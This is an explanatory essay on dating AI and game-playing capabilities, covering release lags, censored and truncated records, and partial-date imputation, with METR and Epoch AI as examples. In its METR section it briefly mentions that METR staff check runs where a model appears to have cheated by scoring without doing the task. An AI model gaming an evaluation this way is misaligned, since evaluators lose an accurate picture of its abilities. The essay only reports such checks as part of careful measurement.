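# Dating Capabilities by First Public Appearance: Lags, Censoring and Biased Rates of Progress

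## What a first public appearance date tells you

To find out when computers reached a given strength at chess, or how quickly language models are improving, people who forecast the progress of artificial intelligence (AI) list systems by date. The date is nearly always the day a company released the model, a paper came out, or a chess program entered a public rating list. Somebody could usually run the system before that day, and outsiders seldom know for how long. The public date is therefore a late estimate of when the capability first existed, and the lag varies between systems.

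### One model and its dates

Claude Mythos Preview, a language model from Anthropic, is a good example of how many days could count as "the" date, because Anthropic published more than companies usually do about the weeks before the launch.

The end of training is the hardest event to pin down. Anthropic had finished training the model by late March 2026, according to a draft blog post of its own that leaked then. But staff were already using an early version in February, and most of the company's published test results come from a later "final snapshot". The same ambiguity goes back at least to GPT-4. In OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, the company put the end of training in August 2022 and added that it had been testing and improving the model ever since. It is not obvious that a model is finished while its maker is still improving it. (Hand-written chess programs have the same problem, since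 the author can always compile another version.)

Anthropic's staff received the first early version of Mythos Preview for internal use on 24 February 2026, according to the company's *System Card* (2026). A few people must have had it slightly sooner, because the company arranged a 24-hour review of the model's behavior before allowing widespread internal use. METR, which measures what AI systems can do, and Epoch AI, which keeps databases of AI models, then tested the model before release. *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI*, a statistician's blog post, dates the version METR tested to February or March.

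The public learned of the model by accident on 26 March, when *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) reported on files that Anthropic had left in an unsecured data store. The company confirmed that some customers were already trying the model. Anthropic officially announced it on 7 April, 42 days after internal use began, but gave access only to selected partner organizations, for cybersecurity work, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. The update log of METR's public results table, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, lists the model's entry under 8 May.

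Ordinary customers waited until 9 June, day 105, when Anthropic launched Fable 5, its first Mythos-class model for general use, as reported in Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Anthropic later suspended access to Fable 5 and restored it on 1 July, a date given in *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026). A single first date therefore doesn't show any later gap in a hosted model's availability.

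These dates also refer to different versions of the software. METR labeled its entry "early", whereas Anthropic's capability scores came from the version it launched on 7 April. *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI* points out that some readers confused the two. The UK's AI Security Institute found a substantial gap between them on some cybersecurity tests. Plotting METR's score at 7 April therefore assigns an early version's result to a later version's date.

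### Availability, appearance and lag

The *availability date*, T, is the date on which a system with the capability first existed in usable form. The *public appearance date*, P, is the earliest date on which a public record shows the system or the capability. The *appearance lag*, L, is the difference between them, so

P = T + L.

For Mythos Preview as available to Anthropic's staff, T is 24 February. P is 26 March, when a newspaper reported a leak, because such a report is a public record. L is therefore 30 days. A forecaster who relied on company announcements would set P to 7 April and get a lag of 42 days.

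T means little unless one specifies who could use the system and for what. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026), a mathematical model of AI release policies, gives each group of actors its own date, the first moment at which that group can use an adequate system for a specified capability. The capability has to be specific because a model might be good enough to find software vulnerabilities but not to carry out an intrusion by itself. Fable 5's launch on 9 June gave the public a Mythos-class model for programming and office work, but Anthropic added safeguards that stop ordinary users from hacking with it, so 9 June was not the public's availability date for hacking.

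People outside the developer may not be able to use a system when it is published. Commey distinguishes the date a developer releases a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from the date a given actor can use them, since a very large model also needs expensive hardware. A company may also announce a model well before it lets anyone outside use it. Epoch AI lists a publication date of 20 December 2024 and a release date of 16 April 2025 for OpenAI's reasoning model o3. If T means "usable by the public", o3 has a lag of minus 117 days.

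If T is defined for the developer's own staff, the lag cannot be negative unless an announcement is false, because a developer cannot demonstrate a capability it does not yet have. P is then a firm upper limit on T, which makes this definition the most useful one for most purposes.

### Why forecasters use the public date anyway

The main advantage of P is that anyone can check it. *A Survey of Large Audio Language Models* (2026) has an unusually explicit rule, ordering every work by its earliest publicly verifiable release date so that comparisons over time stay consistent. For a paper, this is the date of the first preprint. For a model, it is the date of the first technical report, repository, model card or announcement, and later revisions do not change it. Two people who apply such a rule to the same system should arrive at the same day. No comparable rule exists for the day a private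 system became usable, because the company holds the evidence.

Public dates also survive for systems whose developers stopped working on them long ago. Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, reconstructed the progress of chess programs largely from archived copies of rating lists, together with older historical estimates. She found gains of around fifty points a year over four decades on the Elo scale, the usual measure of playing strength. Probably no one could have recovered the day each program first ran properly on its author's machine.

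Public dates are also available for most models. Epoch AI's database has a publication date for 3,718 of 3,731 models but a training time for only 558, according to its documentation. The date field is loosely defined and may hold the date of publication, announcement or release. Other researchers use a single event. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) uses the announcement on each lab's web page where there is one, while *Frontier Lag* (2026) defines the frontier, the best result achieved by any system up to a given date, by what was publicly or commercially available. A researcher can apply any of these conventions to dozens of companies without asking for their cooperation.

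Some forecasts are about P from the start. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* relies on a question from the forecasting site Metaculus about when the first general AI system will be "devised, tested, and publicly announced". A system that a lab had devised and tested in secret would not count until it was publicly announced.

None of this makes P a good measurement of T. Epoch AI's *Open models lag closed models by 4 months* treats release dates as "observed without uncertainty", which is fair for release dates but would be wrong for availability dates. If closed labs hold finished models back for longer than open labs do, the real gap is more than four months.

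### What the record leaves open

Statisticians have standard terms for dates that are only partly known, and an invented example can define the important ones. Four developers each work on a program, and the capability is beating a certain reference opponent. For each developer, T is the month when its staff first had a version that could do this. A forecaster closes the dataset at the end of month 24.

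| Program | True T (hidden from the forecaster) | Last known failure | P | What the forecaster can conclude | Term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | month 3 | none on record | month 8 | T is month 8 or earlier | left-censored |
| B | month 10 | month 9 | month 14 | T is after month 9 and no later than month 14 | interval-censored |
| C | month 27 | month 24 | none yet | T is after month 24 | right-censored |
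| D | month 18 | none on record | never | nothing, as D has no row | right truncation |

Program A is the ordinary case. The forecaster sees only a win in month 8. Since T = P − L, and L can be zero or more, T could be month 8 or any earlier month. The true lag was five months, but a lag of zero would have produced the same record. A date is *left-censored* when we know only that the event happened by a certain time, and a public date on its own always leaves T left-censored.

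For B, the developer also reported that its best version still lost in month 9. This makes T *interval-censored*, meaning that it lies between two known dates. If F is the date of the last known failure, then F < T ≤ P, and the lag must be shorter than P − F. For B, that limit is five months, and the true lag is four. Without an old report of failure, which people wouldn't normally bother to save, the lag has no upper limit.

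However, a failure helps date when a developer gained a capability only if the system that failed was the developer's best at the time. If B's developer had been selling an older version that lost in month 9, the loss would not show what the version in its laboratory could do. Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's best public model when it was released on 5 February 2026, scored well below Mythos Preview, but Anthropic may already have had a better model that day. A weak public model shows only that the public had not yet gained the capability from that company.

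C's developer tests every version and reports that the latest one still loses at the end of month 24. T is then *right-censored*, meaning the forecaster knows only that the event had not happened by the last date observed. The term also applies to scores above the range a scale can measure. METR's scale, for example, is the *time horizon*, the length of task, in human expert time, that a model completes with a given success rate. When METR added Mythos Preview to its table, it also warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours. A model above that limit has a right-censored score even if its date is exact.

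D beat the opponent in month 18, but its developer told nobody, so it has no entry in the dataset. *Right truncation* is the absence from a dataset of systems that exist but have not yet appeared in public. The forecaster can at least count a censored system, because it has an entry with an incomplete date, but a truncated system has no entry, and nothing in the data indicates how many are missing. If D's developer had been planning to publish in month 30, the dataset at month 24 would look the same, so an outsider cannot tell a late system from one that will never appear. If D were the strongest of the four, the forecaster's frontier would have been too low from month 18 onward.

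Programs like D are a realistic worry. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) notes that a company may use a model internally and never release it to the public. Interviewers for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) asked researchers what labs would do with models capable of AI research. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, half expected labs to keep such models internal and a fifth expected public deployment. The sample is small and these are expectations rather than observations, but they concern the systems whose dates forecasters most want.

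Even published systems can be missing from a database for a while. Epoch AI requires reliable documentation that a model exists before adding it. It aims to add prominent models within days, but less prominent ones can take months. The most recent part of any such database is therefore the least complete.

### When, and how fast

Forecasters put these dates to two uses. One is to say when a capability arrived: in which month could a computer first do this? The other is to say how fast capabilities improve, which depends on the spacing between dates. For two systems,

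P₂ − P₁ = (T₂ − T₁) + (L₂ − L₁).

If the two lags are equal, the last term vanishes and the spacing is right however long the lags are. METR (2026) plots time horizons against release dates and finds that the frontier doubled about every 196 days from 2019 to 2025. If every developer had held its models back for exactly 98 days, the doubling time would still be 196 days, but every milestone on the chart would be 98 days late. At any moment, the best private model would have a time horizon about 1.4 times that of the best public one (half a doubling, so the square root of two). Someone using the chart to judge what the labs can do today would seriously underestimate it, and could not detect the error from the fitted trend.

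If the first program to reach a milestone never appeared in public, the recorded arrival date is wrong, possibly by years, but a trend fitted to several dozen other programs may hardly change.

The measured rate of progress can also be wrong when the newer system's date is right. Suppose one system first appeared publicly 90 days after it became available, and the next appeared on the day it became available. The newer system's date is exact, but the measured gap between the two is 90 days too short, so progress seems faster than it was.

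Mixing different kinds of date has the same effect, and is easier to do by accident. Opus 4.6 was released on 5 February 2026, and Mythos Preview was announced 61 days later, on 7 April. Someone trying to be more accurate might use the system card to date Mythos Preview from its first internal use on 24 February, but still date Opus 4.6 from its release. That shortens the gap to 19 days and makes the same gain seem to have come more than three times as fast. The new date is closer to when Anthropic had the capability, but Opus 4.6 was presumably also used internally before its release, and its date has not been moved back to match.

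## How rating lists and model databases assign a first date

Forecasters usually copy dates from a chess rating list or a database of AI models, whose maintainers decide which systems qualify for inclusion and what date to record for each. These decisions vary between sources, as do the systems left out.

### Chess rating lists

The people who run a chess rating list play programs against one another and convert the results into Elo ratings. According to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI*, the Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF) bases its list on thousands of games played on standard computers at tournament speed. A program enters the list once the testers have a copy and have played enough games to rate it.

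Grace used the SSDF list and two others, the Computer Chess Ratings List (CCRL) and the Chess Engine Grand Tournament (CEGT). She relied on archived copies, which adds a little more uncertainty to the dates. If one copy has the old leader at the top and the next has the new one, the change could have happened at any time between the two.

| List | Test conditions | Years of archived copies | Large changes in the top rating |
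|---|---|---|---|
| SSDF | Standard computers at tournament speed, with faster computers from 2008 | 2007–2012 | One jump, around the end of 2008 |
| CCRL | Equivalent to 40 moves in 40 minutes on a 2.4 GHz Athlon 64 X2 | 2006–2013 | Jumps in 2006 and 2008 |
| CEGT | 40 moves in 4 minutes | 2006–2012 | A jump at the end of 2008 and a fall of about 200 points at the start of 2012 |

The CCRL's two jumps came when new versions of Rybka, the strongest program of the time, took the lead. The top rating barely moved the twelve other times the leading program changed. In the SSDF copies, all the progress came in one jump around the end of 2008, and otherwise the top rating drifted down as often as up. The 2006 jump is missing because the archived SSDF copies start in 2007.

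The 2008 jump is harder to interpret. Until then the SSDF had run every program on a 1200 MHz Athlon computer with 256 MB of memory. It then moved some programs to a 2.4 GHz machine with four processor cores and 2 GB. In the same period Deep Rybka 3 overtook Rybka 2.3.1 at the top of the list. Someone with only the SSDF's numbers couldn't tell whether the new computer or the new program caused the jump.

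Grace used the other lists to separate the effect of the new Rybka from that of the new hardware. The CCRL and CEGT ratings also jumped at about that time, and neither group had changed its hardware, so Rybka must have improved a lot. But the average program on the SSDF list also gained 120 points, and old programs don't improve on unchanged hardware. That gain is roughly how much larger the SSDF's jump was than the jumps on the other lists. She concluded that the SSDF had apparently introduced the new Rybka and the new hardware together, and that each had produced a large jump.

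She also checked whether 120 points was a plausible gain from the hardware. Comparisons of Rybka versions on the CCRL list suggested a gain of 30 to 60 points for each doubling of processors, and about 30 for moving from a 32-bit to a 64-bit operating system. Going from one core to four is two doublings, so the extra cores and the 64-bit system together account for between 90 and 150 points. That leaves at most 30 for the doubled clock speed, which chess forum folklore put at 60. The breakdown is rough, but the total of 120 is about right.

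AI Impacts looked at the top programs on the SSDF rating list from 1984 to 2018, using Wikipedia figures it had not verified, and found that the 2008 jump was worth about four years of normal progress. If the testers' change of computers added 120 points, that is 2.4 years' worth at fifty points a year, so more than half of the jump seems to have come from the new computers. Anyone who already owned a faster computer could have had some of those points earlier, so the list may give too late a date for when a program first reached a given rating.

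The Wikipedia figures are also dated less precisely than the list itself, because they give only the leader at the end of each year. A program that took the lead in January appears eleven months late, and one that led only from spring to autumn doesn't appear at all.

Changes in how the testers calculate ratings cause similar problems. At the start of 2012, the top programs on the CEGT list all fell by around 200 points. Grace pointed out that this couldn't be a real decline, since all the software of 2011 was still available. Graham Banks of the CCRL told her that the jumps near the end of the CCRL series also most likely came from experiments with the rating method. Such changes don't affect when a program first entered a list, but they may affect when any program first passed, say, 3,200 points.

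Some important systems could never have entered the SSDF list, because the SSDF tests software that it can run on its own computers. One was Deep Blue, a machine built by IBM, which beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match in 1997. A forecaster who had only the SSDF list would have had to date that capability from some later program.

For Deep Blue and most other early programs, Grace used a compilation by Luke Muehlhauser, who took years and ratings from a book by Hans Moravec and a computer museum's report. MacHack, one of the first programs to play reasonable chess, appears in the compilation twice, under 1965 from the museum's report and under 1970 from Moravec's book. The entries may be for different versions, but a forecaster who needs a single date has to choose between them.

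### Go servers and tournaments

Go programs got their ratings mostly by playing people. The KGS Go Server is a website for human players that also admits programs, or bots. A bot gets a rating after its operator has connected it and it has played enough rated games. Many bots entered the server's computer tournaments without a rating, and Grace presumed that they had not played enough rated games.

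A bot may already be strong when its operator first connects it, in which case that day becomes, in effect, its first date at its own rank and every rank below. The record of Zen19, a variant of one of the best Go programs of the time, begins when it started playing on KGS. It then gained close to one rank a year, and the dates of those gains are much more informative than the first date.

KGS also lets operators use whatever hardware they like, and they tend to use more powerful machines in the more important competitions. Grace cites experiments in which doubling the computation added roughly 100 Elo points, with smaller gains at higher levels. In the middle of the range, a program would win about 65% of its games against a copy of itself with half the computing power. A first date on KGS therefore applies to a program running on a particular computer, and a bot can reach a new rank because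 its operator has temporarily switched to a more powerful machine.

Sensei's Library, a wiki about Go, has a stricter rule. It lists a few KGS bots by when they reached a rating and held it for at least 20 consecutive rated games. This is sensible because ratings fluctuate, and without the rule a bot could be given a date for a rank after a lucky streak, before it was good enough for that rank. This is one of the few ways a public date can be too early.

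The date can depend on how often a bot plays. A bot that plays ten rated games a day can complete the required run of rated games in two days, but one that plays three a week needs nearly seven weeks. The wait delays the entry either way, but it makes the recorded date later only if the editors use the end of the run rather than the start.

The wiki's dates gave Grace about the same rate of progress as her own reading of the KGS data, around one stone a year (a stone is the unit of handicap in Go, worth roughly one rank). She reasonably treated this as a check on her method, but it isn't a check on KGS itself, since the wiki's dates are for bots on the same server.

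The record before KGS is poor. David Fotland, who wrote The Many Faces of Go, warned that earlier programs tended not to play in human tournaments and so never got ratings. For those years Grace used estimates of the programs' strength by Fotland and Sensei's Library, which she classed as "educated guesswork". On a chart these estimates look much like measured ratings, but they show what people in the field believed about the programs.

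One exception is the Ing Cup, a computer Go competition that ran until 2000. Its winner played strong young human players for prizes that grew as the program's handicap shrank. The organizers recorded losses as well as wins, so a forecaster can often say both when a program first won at some handicap and when the best program had last failed. But the record is coarse, because only the winner of the cup could try and the handicap could fall only two stones at a time. The record went from seventeen stones to thirteen in one year, and at another point didn't change for three years. The programs probably improved more evenly. One that became good enough shortly after a challenge had to wait for the next, and might lose its chance if another program won the cup.

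### Epoch AI's database

AI models are dated separately from their testing. Epoch AI dates a model by its publication or launch, rather than by the day its staff add it to the database, and fills in any missing month or day by a fixed rule. If the staff find a paper eight months late, they still use its original publication date. On a chess rating list, a similar delay would have made the program's first date eight months later.

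To enter Epoch AI's database, a model must be reliably documented, include something learned from data, and have been trained. Epoch AI gives the example of the Stochastic Neural Analog Reinforcement Calculator, one of the first machines that learned with a neural network. It has no paper of its own, but it qualifies because other sources confirm that it existed. A theoretical work about similar systems doesn't qualify, however important, because nobody had trained anything. A conventional chess program whose rules were all written by hand wouldn't qualify either, so nobody can use this database to extend the chess lists backwards.

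Many analyses use only the models that Epoch AI marks as notable, which were 1,128 of the 3,731 in its documentation. A model can earn the label in several ways:

- more than 5,000 citations;
- more than a million monthly users;
- a training cost above $1 million, or above 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far if that is more;
- the best performance of its time on a task of real interest;
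- historical significance, or the judgment of Epoch AI's staff.

Citations and users take time to accumulate. A paper published in autumn 2026 may collect its five-thousandth citation in 2029, and its model will then be added to the notable models of 2026. The set of notable models for any recent year is therefore incomplete, however quickly the staff work. If slow recognition is more common for some kinds of model than for others, the recent end of a trend will contain a different mix of models from the older part.

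The performance criterion also builds in a delay. Epoch AI normally requires a result on a recognized benchmark, which is one that has at least 100 citations, at least ten submissions from three or more research groups, or a paper at a reputable peer-reviewed venue. The first system to do something new may well do it before any such benchmark exists. Staff can make exceptions, as they did for the weather model GraphCast, based on a comparison with other models on a weather database.

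When a developer produces several sizes of a model, or saves several versions during training, Epoch AI prefers to list the one that used the most computing power. It may include the others if they are notable themselves. Suppose a company releases a small version in March and a large one in June, and only the large one gets an entry. June is the correct date for the large model, but three months late for anything the small one could already do.

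The database includes models that the public has no way to access, which it labels "Unreleased", so an entry doesn't mean that anyone outside the developer could use the model. It has no entries for models that their developers keep secret.

The staff have also searched some periods far more thoroughly than others. In June 2026 the database had 215 models from before 2010 and 3,306 from later. For the early period, the staff relied mainly on textbooks and reviews instead of searching systematically. Textbooks tend to cover the systems that turned out to matter, so the database could easily be missing an obscure program that did the same thing two years earlier. Even for 2010 to 2018, it had only 131 language models and 152 vision models from deep learning, compared with 1,801 and 536 since 2018. A first date in 1995 is therefore less reliable than one in 2022, even if the database gives an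 exact day for both.

### METR's time horizons

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's chart of scores against release dates. The chart is much smaller, and METR chooses what to include. METR publishes a result once the model is public and it has an estimate it is willing to defend.

METR warns readers that its results are not a complete record of the most capable models. Its staff time is limited, so it gives priority to evaluations that help assess the risks of AI systems acting on their own, though it sometimes tests a model to answer a research question or out of curiosity. When it updated its results page in May 2026, it named Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without a time horizon. All three came from leading companies, so readers could not tell whether the highest point on the chart was the state of the art.

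METR usually takes at least one to two weeks to measure a model. Its staff first connect the model to software that lets it use tools, and try it on a small set of tasks to fix any spurious failures. They then run it six times on each task in a larger set, for about 1,000 runs. People check the runs where the model seems to have cheated by finding a way to score without doing the task. For models with public weights, METR must also find a company that can run them reliably without keeping any data, because the tasks are private.

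The time from a model's release to its appearance on METR's page varies. According to METR's update log, o3 was added on the day of its release in April 2025, Claude Opus 4.6 was added 15 days after its release, and Claude Mythos Preview was added 31 days after Anthropic announced it. These delays do not change the dates on the chart, because METR plots each model by its release date. But someone who checked the chart at the end of April 2026 would not have found Mythos Preview, which had been announced three weeks earlier.

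Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed METR's results for 26 AI systems. With so few systems, omitting the first model to pass a milestone can shift the recorded date to that of the next tested model to pass it, which might be months later. A second database won't necessarily help, because Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* takes its figures directly from METR and so lacks any model METR skipped.

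METR has also changed its test setup, as the SSDF did in 2008. In January 2026 it expanded its set of tasks from 170 to 228, more than doubled the number that take a person eight hours or longer, from 14 to 31, and changed the software that runs the tests. It then re-estimated 14 of its 33 models. It left out some of the others because they had been far from the frontier when they were released and were unlikely to affect the trend. The estimates changed mainly because of the new tasks and random noise, and the new software contributed relatively little. Because those 14 models have both old and new estimates, readers can tell how much of a difference in their scores comes from the new test.

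METR changed the tasks again in November 2026. It added some that would take people far longer than anything in the original set, along with more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The restriction to public models remained, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes its evidence as coming from evaluations of such models.

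By then METR knew of several models that this restriction excluded. Earlier that month it had published the results of an 11-week investigation of research inside Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists the unreleased models that METR described under codenames. Anthropic had finished training Model 2 in July 2026, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October. Another model, called Unreleased 2022, dated from that year. None of them has a release date, so METR cannot plot them on its chart.

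Epoch AI could perhaps list the same four models, since METR's report documents that they exist. Its date field would presumably show November 2026, when the public first heard of them. That would be a few months late for the three recent models and about four years late for the one from 2022.

### Submitting, testing and publishing

A system can work well for years without getting a date on any of these lists. To get one, an author has to give the testers a copy, an operator has to connect a bot to KGS, or a company has to publish something. The timing depends partly on things other than capability, such as prize money, tournament calendars, product launches and how much time the testers have.

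The records differ in which of these events they use for the date. Suppose a chess program first runs properly in January, goes on sale in March, and the testers finish rating it in June. Dating it by its first appearance on the rating list, as Grace did with the archived copies, gives a lag of five months. METR plots scores at the release date, which would give a lag of two months. A forecaster who puts chess programs and language models on the same timeline should first move the chess programs to their release dates, where those are known.

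## Unknown and partial dates

Many old programs have only a year as their recorded release date. For example, the compilation Grace used for her early chess figures lists Deep Blue under 1997, without a month or day. Plotting these programs on a chart requires picking a day, and a bad choice can change the apparent rate of progress.

### Epoch AI's rule

Under Epoch AI's *Epoch Database Guide*, last edited in February 2024, staff enter the 15th of the month if they know only the year and month, and 1 July if they know only the year. Epoch AI's current documentation has the same rule. Deep Blue won its match on 11 May 1997, so if staff knew only the year, they would enter a date 51 days too late.

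The rule is reasonable, but users can't see where the staff have applied it. No field in the documentation marks a date as filled in. The confidence field covers only training compute, parameter count and dataset size. The column list on DataHub, a site that mirrors Epoch AI's files, includes lower and upper bounds for training compute but none for the date.

The sample record in Epoch AI's *Biology AI Models Documentation*, for example, gives the publication date of DNABERT, a model of DNA sequences, as 15 August 2021. That may be the real day, or the staff may have known only the month. The second seems more likely, because 15 August was a Sunday, an unusual day for a journal to publish.

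We can estimate how many dates are filled in but can't identify which ones. About one real date in thirty falls on the 15th of a month, so by chance 3,718 dates should include roughly 122 on the 15th and about ten on 1 July. Any large excess is probably due to the rule for filling in dates.

### How clinical trials and libraries record partial dates

People who run clinical trials have the same problem, because patients often remember only the year they started taking a drug. They solve this by keeping two datasets. The first holds what the investigators collected, and the US National Cancer Institute (NCI 2019) specifies that nobody should fill in missing parts of dates in this dataset. If a patient remembers only October 2019, the entry stays "2019-10".

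The second dataset is for analysis. Under guidance from the US drug regulator (FDA, 2025), companies should fill in a partial date there only if the planned analysis requires it. They should flag the date, explain the method, and keep the original text alongside. The flags come from CDISC (2019), a standards body for clinical research. D means that someone filled in the day, M the month and day, and Y the whole date. If Epoch AI used these codes, the dates it filled in as the 15th of a month would carry a D and those it filled in as 1 July an M, and users could leave them out or treat them differently.

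Librarians and archivists have gone further and devised a notation for dates they know only in part. It is set out in the Library of Congress' *Extended Date/Time Format (EDTF) Specification* (2019), and the international standard ISO 8601-2, published by ISO (2019), covers the same features. Some of the notation suits capability dates well:

| Notation | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1985-04-XX | an unspecified day in April 1985 |
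| 1985-XX-XX | an unspecified day in 1985 |
| 1984? | possibly 1984 |
| 2004-06~ | approximately June 2004 |
| [..1984] | 1984 or an earlier year |
| [1760-12..] | December 1760 or a later month |

The square brackets can express a left-censored date exactly. OpenAI's o3 has a publication date of 20 December 2024, so without other evidence, the date its staff could first use it is written [..2024-12-20]. A slash is for a whole period, not a single unknown day within it, so 2004-06/2006-08 means a period that lasted from June 2004 to August 2006, such as the time a product was on sale.

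### Choosing a day

Most statistical software needs a complete date, not "1994-XX-XX". There are several ways to fill in the missing parts or avoid needing them. The errors in the table are calculated as if the true date were equally likely to be any day of the year.

| Method | What "1994" becomes | Typical error (root mean square) | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| First day | 1 January 1994 | 210 days, always too early | a lower limit |
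| Last day | 31 December 1994 | 210 days, always too late | an upper limit |
| Midpoint | 1 July 1994 | 105 days, in either direction | fitting a trend |
| Dropping the record | nothing | none, but the system is lost | when very few dates are partial |
| Storing an interval | 1 January to 31 December 1994 | none | methods that accept intervals |
| Multiple imputation | a different random day in each of several copies | varies between copies | showing how much the result depends on the missing dates |

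The right way to fill in a partial date depends on what the date is for. In clinical trials, a common question is whether a side effect began while the patient was taking the drug. When only the month of a start date is known, PHUSE, an association for people who work with such data, recommends using the first day of that month, or the date of the first dose if the patient took it that month. This treats any event that might have begun during treatment as if it did. End dates usually become the last day of the month. These rules are suitably cautious for judging safety, but they make every event look as long as it could have been, so PHUSE warns against calculating durations from such dates. The same warning applies to forecasters, because a rate of progress is a gain divided by a duration.

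The midpoint of the year is the wrong choice for setting limits on an availability date, T. The public date is the upper limit on T, so if a program first worked in October 1994 and came out in November, an entry of 1 July would put that limit three months before the program existed. When only the year is known, 31 December is the only safe upper limit. The last known failure gives the lower limit, so a loss sometime in 1994 shows only that T was after 1 January.

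Other evidence can narrow the range of possible dates before one is chosen. Admiral's *Date and Time Imputation* describes clinical trial software that lets users supply dates that the filled-in date must not precede or follow. The software ignores any limit that contradicts the known part of the date. If the record gives February 2019 and the limits are 14 January and 25 February, the latest possible date is 25 February. If a chess program is dated only "1996" but played in a tournament on 9 August of that year, it must have appeared by then. The midpoint of the possible range moves from 1 July to about 20 April, and the typical error falls from 105 days to 64.

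Multiple imputation takes more work. The forecaster makes, say, twenty copies of the dataset, draws a random day for each partial date in each copy, and fits the trend to each copy separately. The estimate is the average of the twenty slopes. Its margin of error combines the uncertainty in each slope with the variation between slopes, so it reflects the missing dates as well as the noise in the scores.

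However, the draws need to take the scores into account. If programs are improving, the better programs of 1994 probably came out later in the year. Drawing days purely at random ignores this and makes the trend too flat. If all the dates are year-only and spread evenly over N years, the slope is too low by a fraction 1/N², which is 1% over ten years and 11% over three. Entering 1 July for every program is cruder but avoids this bias.

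### Why the midpoint is usually good enough for a trend

If a date is equally likely to fall anywhere in a period, its standard deviation is the length of the period divided by the square root of 12. This is about 9 days for a month and about 105 days for a year.

An error of 105 days sounds serious, but it barely affects the slope of a straight line. Write M for the assigned midpoint and U for the unknown difference, so that P = M + U. If a program's score rises steadily by b points a year, then

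score = a + bP + e = a + bM + (bU + e),

where a is a constant and e is the ordinary scatter of scores around the line. The error in the date ends up as extra scatter in the score. Since U averages zero and has nothing to do with M, the slope is still b on average.

Statisticians call this *Berkson error*, in which the true value scatters around the assigned one. In the more familiar kind of measurement error, the recorded value scatters around the true one, as when programmers try to remember when they finished something. That kind does flatten a trend, because it spreads the recorded dates more widely than the real ones.

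Chess programs gained about fifty points a year, so the Berkson error from a year-only date adds about 14 points of scatter, which is small compared with the differences between programs. Language models are improving faster. If their time horizons double every 196 days, the typical error of 105 days in a year-only date is a little over half a doubling, and a typical model dated only by year would look about 1.45 times too good or too bad for its date. For a model with a known month, the factor is only 1.03.

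The argument depends on U averaging zero, which it won't if the true dates cluster in one part of the year. Suppose the old records are papers from a conference held every December. Entering 1 July dates them all about five months too early. If the newer records have exact dates, the measured time between old and new is about five months too long, and over ten years the rate of progress comes out about 4% too low.

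Selecting the best systems has a similar effect. If a table lists only the strongest program of each year, that program probably appeared in the second half of the year, after programs had more time to improve. The slope is still right if every date is year-only, because all the dates are early by about the same amount, but it is wrong if the recent dates are exact.

The midpoint also helps little when comparing a single pair of systems, because the errors have no other pairs to average out over. The gap between two year-only dates has a standard deviation of about 149 days.

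### Old dates entered as 1 January

Mixing rules causes more trouble than using any one rule throughout. Suppose a chess program that appeared sometime in 1995 is recorded as 1 January 1995, while another is recorded with its exact date, 1 July 2005. On average, a program from 1995 came out in the middle of the year, so the true gap is about 10 years, but the recorded gap is 10.5.

If the new program is 500 points stronger, the true rate is 50 points a year. The calculated rate is 500 / 10.5, or 47.6, which is about 5% too low. The error is larger over shorter gaps, so with a true gap of two years, the calculated rate would be 20% too low.

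If both programs were dated only by year and entered as 1 January, the errors would cancel on average, as equal lags do. The switch from year-only to exact dates causes the bias. On a chart of many systems, it looks like six months in which nothing happened, and a reader could easily invent a historical reason for the gap.

Software often fills in the missing parts of a date with the lowest possible value, so a forecaster can end up with 1 January without choosing it. According to a forum post by stefanspiska, the health-record database EHRbase does this. It stores a partial date both as the original text, which keeps the true precision, and as a number that treats the missing month and day as 1. Comparisons use the number, so "2023" behaves like 1 January 2023. Epoch AI's rule avoids this because its files always contain a full date.

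### False ties and wrong order

Epoch AI's rule assigns the same date to every system whose date is known only as 1994. This has little effect on a fitted line, but it can badly distort the frontier, which depends on the order in which systems appeared.

Suppose three chess programs came out in February, June and October of 1994, each 20 points stronger than the best program before it. With exact dates, the frontier rises in three small steps. If all three are dated 1 July, it jumps by 60 points in a day, more than a year's normal progress, and then stays flat. Anyone looking for sudden breakthroughs would mistake this jump for one.

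The number of record-breaking programs may also depend on the order of rows in the file. If the software reads the October program first, the other two never count as records.

The order can also be wrong when there is no tie. Suppose one program is dated 10 June 1994 and another only "1994". If the second is assigned 1 July, the first appears to be three weeks earlier. But if the second was equally likely to have appeared on any day of the year, there is a 44% chance that it came first.

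Partial dates kept as text sort before every full date in the same month or year, as Tom and Mazi discussed on a forum for the statistics software SAS. For example, "1994" comes before "1994-02-10". Someone who sorts the list to find the first system with some capability will therefore tend to pick the one with the vaguest date.

### The earliest of several uncertain dates

Suppose five programs reached a milestone in 1994, in unknown months. The milestone's date is that of the earliest program, which usually appeared well before the middle of the year, so dating all five programs to 1 July usually puts the milestone too late. If the dates are independent and each is equally likely to be any day of the year, the earliest of n dates falls on average 1/(n + 1) of the way through the year. For five programs that is about 1 March, so 1 July is four months too late on average. For two programs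 it is two months too late.

Wrong dates push the answer in the opposite direction from partial dates. Suppose five programs appeared at the same time, but their dates were recorded from memory, with normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of one year. The earliest recorded date is the one with the largest error in the early direction, and on average it would be about 1.2 years too early. This bias grows as a forecaster searches more sources. MacHack has entries under both 1965 and 1970, and always using the earliest record would give 1965 even if that entry were a mistake.

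It is safer to report the first appearance as a range. If the partial dates are correct, the range runs from the earliest possible date of any program to the earliest of the programs' latest possible dates. For the program dated 10 June 1994 and the one dated only "1994", the first appearance was between 1 January and 10 June 1994.

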